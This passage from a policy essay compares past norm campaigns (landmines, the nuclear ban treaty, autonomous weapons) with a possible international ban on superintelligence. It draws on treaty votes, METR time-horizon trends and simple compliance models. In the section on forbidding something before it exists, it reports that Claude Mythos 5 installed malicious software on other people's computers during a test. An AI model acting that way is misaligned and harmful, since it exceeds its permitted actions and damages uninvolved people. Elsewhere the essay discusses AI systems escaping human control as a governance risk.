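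The treaty prohibits making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join. It can also join first if it immediately takes its weapons out of operation and, within 60 days, submits a plan for destroying them. No country has used either route.

When the treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, 75 states had joined and another 26 had signed, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries, and the parties alone exceed the one-third share that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. But all nine nuclear-armed states remain outside: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear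 protection, also remain outside, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes.

The world still has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and no party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons owns any of them. *Key Findings and Recommendations* (2025), by the treaty's scientific advisers, reports that China held about 600 at the beginning of 2025 and was probably adding more, as were India, Pakistan and North Korea. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

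The review conference ended on 4 December with agreement on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. The parties put off creating a trust fund to pay for this help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Helping victims is worthwhile, and the parties can do it without the nuclear powers, but they cannot make any state disarm.

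### Whether a ban can stigmatise a weapon its owners keep

Supporters of the nuclear ban reply that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable before its owners give it up. Landmines provide some precedent, since the United States stopped producing them for years without joining the treaty that bans them. Researchers can check the claim for nuclear weapons by looking at whether banks and pension funds refuse to invest in missile manufacturers, because such investment is legal in most countries and refusal is usually voluntary.

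PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, have tracked these choices for years, with encouraging early results. ICAN's *New report 101 financial institutions have restricted investments in nuclear weapons* counted 24 more exclusion policies than the previous survey, and many of the institutions cited the treaty as a reason. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* summarises a later survey that profiled 109 institutions. Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* reported that the number of institutions with significant ties to nuclear weapon producers had dropped by a quarter since the treaty came into force in 2021.

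*Investing in the Arms Race*, published by PAX and ICAN in April 2026, found that this number had risen again, from 260 institutions in the previous report to 301. They held more than $709 billion in the producers' shares and bonds, an increase of over $195 billion. Rising share prices may explain part of that increase, but not why investors returned. Governments and arms manufacturers had been pressing the financial industry to support defence, and some institutions announced they would adjust their policies. PAX and ICAN want the treaty to succeed, so their evidence against its influence is especially credible.

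The stigma therefore seems real but weak, and it faded when governments began to prepare for war. The treaty also does poorly on Finnemore and Sikkink's test. American officials once made excuses for using landmines, whereas the three governments that rejected the nuclear ban in 2017 defended deterrence as necessary and did not accept that possessing nuclear weapons was wrong. The taboo on using nuclear weapons is much stronger, but it is decades older than the treaty.

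### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have tried to keep the military powers in the negotiations. The coalition Stop Killer Robots began its campaign in 2013, the same year a UN human rights expert called for a moratorium. Governments took up the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that Canada left to get a landmine treaty. The convention has 128 parties, any of which can block a decision. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, after the United States dropped its opposition, but have not banned another weapon since.

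#### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has no such veto. Its disarmament committee adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), and it has passed others since:

| Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
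| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In 2026 the number in favour recovered to 163, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These majorities overstate the support for a ban, because the resolutions did not start treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the 2025 text merely asked the Geneva forum to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation". Two months earlier, only 42 states had jointly said they were ready to begin negotiating from that draft. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) records that the United States voted for the first resolution, which did not commit it to a treaty.

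China abstained in the UN votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) also lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland among the abstentions. A year later, all four were leaving the landmine treaty. Governments that fear invasion seem reluctant to rule out any weapon that might help them.

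#### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards treaty talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's November review conference open negotiations on a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to one.

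Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the existing laws of war were sufficient, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The UN talks on autonomous weapons ran overnight and ended just before five in the morning on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. Delegates gave a group of experts two more years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

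The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the agreement to keep drafting a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "Diplomats are very slow." Three weeks earlier, Pope Leo had asked governments to take concrete steps towards a ban, and the agreement barely counts as one. It also meant that governments would miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for opening negotiations.

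Ninety-eight states is more than three times the number that wanted an immediate landmine ban when Canada left the consensus talks. None of the seven sponsors has yet done what Canada did. They may fear another treaty like the nuclear ban, which nuclear-armed countries ignore. Some of their allies may not want to offend Ukraine. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause.

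The case for leaving is still stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries could build or buy cheap armed drones, so a treaty among willing countries would restrain some likely users, as the landmine treaty did. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a ban that none of them joins doesn't restrain any country that has them.

### How little of frontier AI a majority of states would cover

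Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons more than landmines in this respect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset of large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset runs only to March 2025 and covers perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the shares are rough. But the leading developers in late 2026 are still American, and their closest competitors are mostly Chinese.

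On those figures, the other 191 members of the United Nations could all ban superintelligence and cover about a tenth of the computing power. One-third of the members, about 65 countries, could do so and cover almost none of it. Counting adopters says little about AI unless one also asks who they are:

| Demand | Governments behind it | Critical states |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, December 1997 | 122 signed | Britain, France and South Africa signed; the United States, Russia, India and China did not |
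| Nuclear weapons ban, November 2026 | 75 joined and 26 more signed | None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part |
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | 98 supported it or were open to it | The United States and Russia opposed it |
| Paris Call on AI, November 2026 | 6 signed | Neither the United States nor China signed |

A few countries have influence over frontier AI out of proportion to their share of computing power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory they need. The three countries' governments could in theory slow every frontier developer at once, but all three rely on the United States for defence and would be unlikely to use this power against its wishes. The Netherlands has already restricted ASML's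 sales to China under American pressure.

The European Union has a different kind of influence because developers want its customers. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that sell the most capable models in Europe and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Act can change how a company tests a product, since writing a separate safety process for each market is expensive. It does not cover a model that an American company builds and uses only inside its own laboratory, the case that most worries campaigners against superintelligence.

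Chesterman adds that companies now make many of the important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Governments keep the power to close markets, cut off supplies and prosecute. The United States and China are critical states mainly because they have that power over the developers on their territory. California has some of this power too, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are headquartered there.

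### The American position

President Trump's public statements about AI changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

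These statements can be reconciled, because Trump accepts controls that companies run themselves and his administration can shape, but rejects those that a legislature or a foreign body could impose. Cusimano Love wrote in the summer that the American government had "largely abdicated" its role in AI safeguards. That description has been too strong since the accord, but a president who opposes robust regulation at home is unlikely to accept it from a treaty.

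The Trump administration has been especially hostile to the United Nations. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Presidents of both parties also opposed the campaigns against nuclear and autonomous weapons, so a new president would not necessarily change the American position.

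### The Chinese position

China's leaders use language much closer to the campaigners'. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain "always under human control", echoing the Global AI Governance Initiative his government published in October 2023. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The government has required companies to submit public chatbots for official review since 2023, so it already has officials who can stop a product.

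Human control is still a principle in Finnemore's sense, because it doesn't specify which models a company must not build. China's record on autonomous weapons is another reason for caution, since it abstained on resolutions that at least 161 other countries supported. Its interests could lead it to support or oppose limits. A country that is behind in a race has something to gain if everyone slows down, as long as the limit doesn't preserve the leader's advantage. American officials recognize this too, and may suspect a Chinese proposal for that reason.

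The two governments have agreed on a little. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to explore a notification mechanism. A mechanism for warning each other about dangerous AI systems would not require either government to limit development, but it would get officials on both sides used to exchanging information they now keep secret.

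### France, Canada and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, as Stanciuc reported. Google and Meta did not sign.

Unusually, more companies than governments signed the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not, so France won commitments from some developers directly. Landmine campaigners could not bypass governments this way, because an army cannot sign a treaty that its government rejects. But a company can drop its promise when a competitor starts to catch up, and the phrase "where appropriate" would make a breach hard to prove.

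France has also changed its emphasis since February 2025, when it hosted an international summit on AI. Chesterman reports that many attendees described the summit as closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. The French government wants to attract AI companies as well as regulate them, so it is a less single-minded champion than Canada was in 1996.

On 23 November, António Guterres gave governments a year to agree on AI safeguards and called for independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two days earlier, the Geneva conference had ended without meeting his deadline for autonomous weapons. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press these demands.

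Two newer United Nations bodies could help. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI but do not prescribe policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. Neither can impose a limit, but the panel could give governments an agreed set of facts, as the Red Cross's meetings of experts did before the ban on blinding lasers. Both bodies are also open to everyone. Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and about a hundred other countries to none.

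### Who could play Canada's part

A champion would have to call a conference, offer a draft and refuse to let unwilling governments veto it. Several countries could do that. France has the diplomatic network and has already brought developers into talks. Canada has the experience, and Hinton and Bengio live there. The Dutch government published the September 2026 leaders' statement on keeping AI under human control. The Netherlands also has ASML, so other governments would have a practical reason to listen.

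The most plausible champion would be a coalition of these three, perhaps with Brazil so that the demand did not come only from rich Western countries. Brazil also helped lead the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons. None of the four seems ready. Canada risked American displeasure over landmines when it had few other quarrels with Washington, whereas a limit on frontier AI would affect some of the most valuable US companies.

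Copying Canada exactly would probably fail. Axworthy could go ahead without the Americans because a landmine ban still protected farmers in Angola and Cambodia, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would protect almost nobody from superintelligence. The champion might do better to prepare a treaty that takes effect only when both have joined. In the meantime, the other members could work out thresholds and train inspectors, and no country would have to restrain itself alone. The nuclear ban treaty entered into force after any 50 ratifications, so its supporters achieved a legal success without giving any nuclear power a reason to hurry.

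### What might move Washington or Beijing

#### Elections

Britain changed its landmine policy within weeks of a change of government in 1997. The US Congress elected in November 2026 could pass a law on frontier AI in 2027, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A different president could take office in January 2029 at the earliest, when Christiano's three years would be nearly over. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so campaigners have to reach a few senior officials, most plausibly through Chinese scientists those officials trust.

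#### An incident

Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions have required a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He allows for exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, the agreement that protected the ozone layer. He thinks AI is a harder case because it is moving fast and governments do not agree on the problem.

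The break-ins of 2026 were small crises that helped produce a voluntary accord. A worse incident might produce a treaty, but it could also speed up competition. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb, and governments did not establish the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1957. An AI system that crippled a country's banks might convince its leaders that the technology was too dangerous, or that they needed a more capable system before their rivals built one. Campaigners can influence which lesson people draw by having a specific proposal ready beforehand.

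#### Reciprocal assurance

Trump's condition, that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China, suggests a third possibility. Each government might accept a limit if it were confident that the other would keep it. A simple model shows how confident it would have to be. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps to the limit. Let L be what a government loses if it holds back while its rival races, compared with both of them racing. Let G be what it gains if both hold back, compared with racing ahead while the rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice when

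p > L / (L + G)

If L is nine times as large as G, a government must be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will comply. Few American officials have that much confidence in Beijing's promises. Inspections would raise p. They would also lower L, because a government that detected cheating early could resume its own work before it fell far behind. If L fell to equal G, the government would need to be only a little over 50 per cent sure.

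The formula works only if G is positive, meaning that a government would rather see both sides stop than win the race. If its leaders think that superintelligence would obey them and give them a lasting advantage, G is negative, and verification alone cannot persuade them to hold back. G could change if they came to believe that even the winner would lose control of the system, and scientists or religious leaders they respect may be better placed to convince them of this than a rival government.

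## Where the comparison with past campaigns fails

Even with clear harm, identifiable violators and willing governments, a campaign against superintelligence could still fail, because frontier AI differs from landmines and the slave trade in other ways too.

### Years for a norm, months for a model

Most past campaigns took much longer than AI campaigners think they have:

| Norm | Start of the campaign | Turning point | Years |
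|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage | Seneca Falls convention, 1848 | Twentieth state adopts it, 1930 | 82 |
| Britain's ban on the slave trade | Quaker petition, 1783 | Act of Parliament, 1807 | 24 |
| Blinding lasers | Swedish proposal, 1973 | Treaty, 1995 | 22 |
| Infant formula marketing | *The Baby Killer*, 1974 | World Health Assembly code, 1981 | 7 |
| Landmines | International campaign, 1992 | A third of states in support, 1997 | 5 |
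| Recombinant DNA | Scientists ask for a review, 1973 | Voluntary pause, 1974 | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | Stop Killer Robots, 2013 | None by December 2026 | 13 so far |

Researchers have dated a tipping point only for suffrage and landmines. The other rows use the date of the first rule, except the recombinant DNA row, which uses the date of the pause itself.

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (as timed on human experts) that the model completes about half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, and ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus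 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a campaign as fast as the one against landmines had started when models could do tasks that take a person twelve hours. With a seven-month doubling time, by the tipping point models could do tasks that take about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a four-month doubling time, which would raise that to nearly 200 years of full-time work. Few trends continue that long, so the second figure is not a literal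 prediction.

The time horizon estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in January METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent gains more impressive than earlier ones of the same proportion.

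Models are also weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. Tests for METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), required models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. The most dangerous abilities may therefore arrive later than the horizons suggest.

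A treaty on AI has to cover a technology that keeps changing. The mines that governments banned in 1997 worked much like those campaigners had objected to in 1992, whereas an AI model that alarms legislators today may be obsolete before they vote. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Chesterman cites David Collingridge's dilemma that rules for a technology are easy to impose early, when nobody is sure of the risks, but hard to impose by the time the risks are clear. Fast progress shortens the time between those two stages.

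The landmine campaign is still evidence that governments can move quickly. Counting from the open letter of March 2023, an equally fast campaign on AI would reach its tipping point in early 2028. Finnemore and Sikkink also suspected in 1998 that norms were spreading faster than before, since the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years. But the landmine campaigners of 1992 built on objections the Red Cross had been making since the 1970s. A tipping point also comes well before a working system of inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours an international AI agency and notes that the equivalent arrangements for nuclear energy took decades.

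It may be better to limit the speed of development first, giving slower institutions time to agree on the rest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the models' alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from current models.

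### When one violator is enough

Most norms, including the one against landmines, do good even if some states ignore them. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment affected a few children, and other scientists could go on refusing to repeat it. A norm against building an AI system that could escape human control is different because the first breach might cause the disaster the norm was meant to prevent.

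Suppose n developers are each likely to comply in a given year with probability p. The chance that all of them comply for t years is

P = p^(n × t)

If six developers each independently have a 95 per cent chance of complying each year, the chance that all of them comply is 74 per cent over one year and 40 per cent over three. For a 90 per cent chance of three years without a breach, each developer would need about a 99.4 per cent chance of complying each year.

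This calculation assumes independence, meaning that a developer's decision in one year tells us nothing about its rivals' decisions or its own in later years. Real companies watch one another and face the same inspectors. If all six always complied or cheated together, the three-year figure would be 0.86. The truth is probably somewhere in between. (A breach that provokes other breaches makes matters worse, but it does not change the chance of the first one.)

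Having few developers makes enforcement easier. Belfield counted five to ten companies that governments would need to watch, and found that many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three firms. By comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A would-be violator in China would also have trouble replacing American chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. Belfield admits that his plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made large clusters unnecessary. Algorithms are already improving fast enough to undermine fixed limits on computing power.

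An imperfect norm can also provide extra time. In the example, the first breach comes in about the fourth year on average, so the norm lasts longer than the year or two Amodei wants.

Not every breach would end in catastrophe. Suppose each forbidden system had a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, and that without a norm all six developers would build one every year. The chance of at least one disaster in three years would be about 85 per cent. With the 95 per cent norm, it would be about 9 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show how much good an imperfect norm could do. The norm would help less if any such system would almost certainly escape control. The three-year risk would then be about 60 per cent even with the norm, and the norm's main benefit would be delay.

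### What the world would give up

Governments found it fairly easy to renounce blinding lasers because their militaries had little need for them. AI promises far more. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic has put its total addressable market, the revenue available if it could sell to every possible customer, at $30 trillion. Chesterman observes that large parts of the economy now depend on the success of AI companies. He also says that in the talks on autonomous weapons, the countries best able to deploy them tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

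The slave trade was profitable too, and Britain gave it up at a cost of nearly 2 per cent of national income a year, so high profits don't rule out restraint. But opponents of AI limits can make the humanitarian argument that limits would leave sick people without a cure, and nobody could say that about ending the slave trade. Britain also had the world's strongest navy and did not expect abolition to leave it at a rival's mercy, whereas American and Chinese officials fear that falling behind in AI would leave their own countries in that position.

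Campaigners can reduce this obstacle by asking for less. The laser ban let armies keep their rangefinders, and the biologists of 1974 deferred only two types of experiment. A ban on superintelligence would similarly let companies keep selling their current models and perhaps build specialised ones for medicine. Nobody knows whether the cures Amodei expects need systems far more capable than today's, so it is unclear how much of the benefit such a ban would preserve.

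### Developers who campaign for limits

Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, is among the most prominent people asking for slower AI development, whereas arms manufacturers did not lead the campaign against landmines. In September 2026, he proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

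#### Why a developer might be believed

People tend to trust a warning from someone who would profit by keeping quiet. Developers also have first-hand knowledge that bishops lack. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the risk above 10 per cent within ten years.

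A developer can also spread a norm among its competitors. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If he is right, this works much like the praise and censure that spread norms among governments. However, he is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures.

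#### Why it might serve the developer

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already has. He also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic can stay independent. If the company's backers pay them well, they depend on those backers, but if they earn a fifth of what the people beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Bank supervisors work in a similar way, but the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Trent calls the word "frontier" a moat, meaning a barrier that protects established companies from new ones.

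Part of this criticism is overstated. Karpf says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, but the September essay already called for governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and the November one proposed legislation. A speed limit might also hurt Anthropic considerably. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But a limit that slowed every company equally would also help the leading company stay ahead.

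The biologists of 1974 set a stricter standard, because they stopped the experiments they asked others to stop. Anthropic has delayed one training run, as Lotz reported, but it is still building frontier models. Karpf remarked in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. By 20 November the company had held what Newsroom America called a "blockbuster IPO", and it now has public shareholders who expect growth.

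Developers' warnings are more useful to campaigners as evidence of danger than as a guide to what the rules should say. An admission that a product might kill people is hard to explain as self-interest alone, but a proposed rule may favour the company that wrote it. Chesterman complains more broadly that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

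### Forbidding something before it exists

Most norms about weapons began with their use. Chesterman traces the modern taboo on chemical weapons largely to the trenches of Ypres and Passchendaele. Landmine campaigners started with the harm mines did to civilians and ended with a treaty that bans production as well as use. The nuclear taboo restrains governments from using bombs they already own. A norm against superintelligence would have to begin by forbidding anyone to create it.

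Governments give up less under a ban on using a weapon than under a ban on making it, because they can keep the weapon in case an enemy breaks the rule. A ban on use is also easier to monitor, since an attack has witnesses. But making and using are harder to separate with AI. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on other people's computers during a test, when nobody was trying to use it against them. If a much more capable system could do serious damage while its developers were still testing it, a rule about use would apply too late to prevent that damage.

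Physicists faced a similar problem between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises research on Leó Szilárd, who tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission work secret and warned politicians about the danger. Katja Grace studied his efforts and found that their success was limited or ambiguous at best. They probably made physicists more aware of where their research could lead, but did not prevent the bomb.

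Bans on making something have worked better when applied to countries that did not yet have it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, and nearly all have complied. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The superpowers did not have to give up their own weapons. A ban on superintelligence would bind the leading countries first. It would have one advantage over nuclear disarmament, though, because no government would have to destroy a weapon it already relied on.

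### Which nuclear lessons researchers accept

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. They agree on some lessons much more than on others:

| Proposed lesson | View among the researchers |
|---|---|
| AI competition as a whole is an arms race | Mostly rejected, because AI has many civilian uses |
| A plan that preserves one country's lead will fail | Commonly drawn from the first American plan for international control |
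| Governments should copy the International Atomic Energy Agency | Mostly rejected as a direct copy, though many would borrow some of its functions |
| Governments should control chips as they control uranium | Popular, with doubts about hidden chips and leaked models |
| Secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading | Disputed |
| Inspectors could verify limits on AI | Disputed |

The American plan in the second row was the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Amodei's proposal could meet the same objection. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and Chinese officials may well see that as a request to stay behind.

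Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He argues that even security that tight would leave rival AI teams close behind, so developers should not put off safety work in the hope of a long lead. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs.

The dispute over verification is mainly about what inspectors would check. Sceptics stress that software is easy to hide and changes quickly. Baker argues that the difficulties could shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on chips and develop verification methods early.

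Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against critics who say the two technologies are too different. She argues that a policy that worked for uranium can be instructive even if it would fail for software, and that the early proposals for international control make equally ambitious ideas about AI easier to discuss. Her argument is sound, but she included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so her sample was less likely to include researchers who found the comparison useless. The works also include a warning that there has been only one nuclear age, which cannot be rerun. Radical proposals had a brief opening between 1944 and 1951, in large part because of the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
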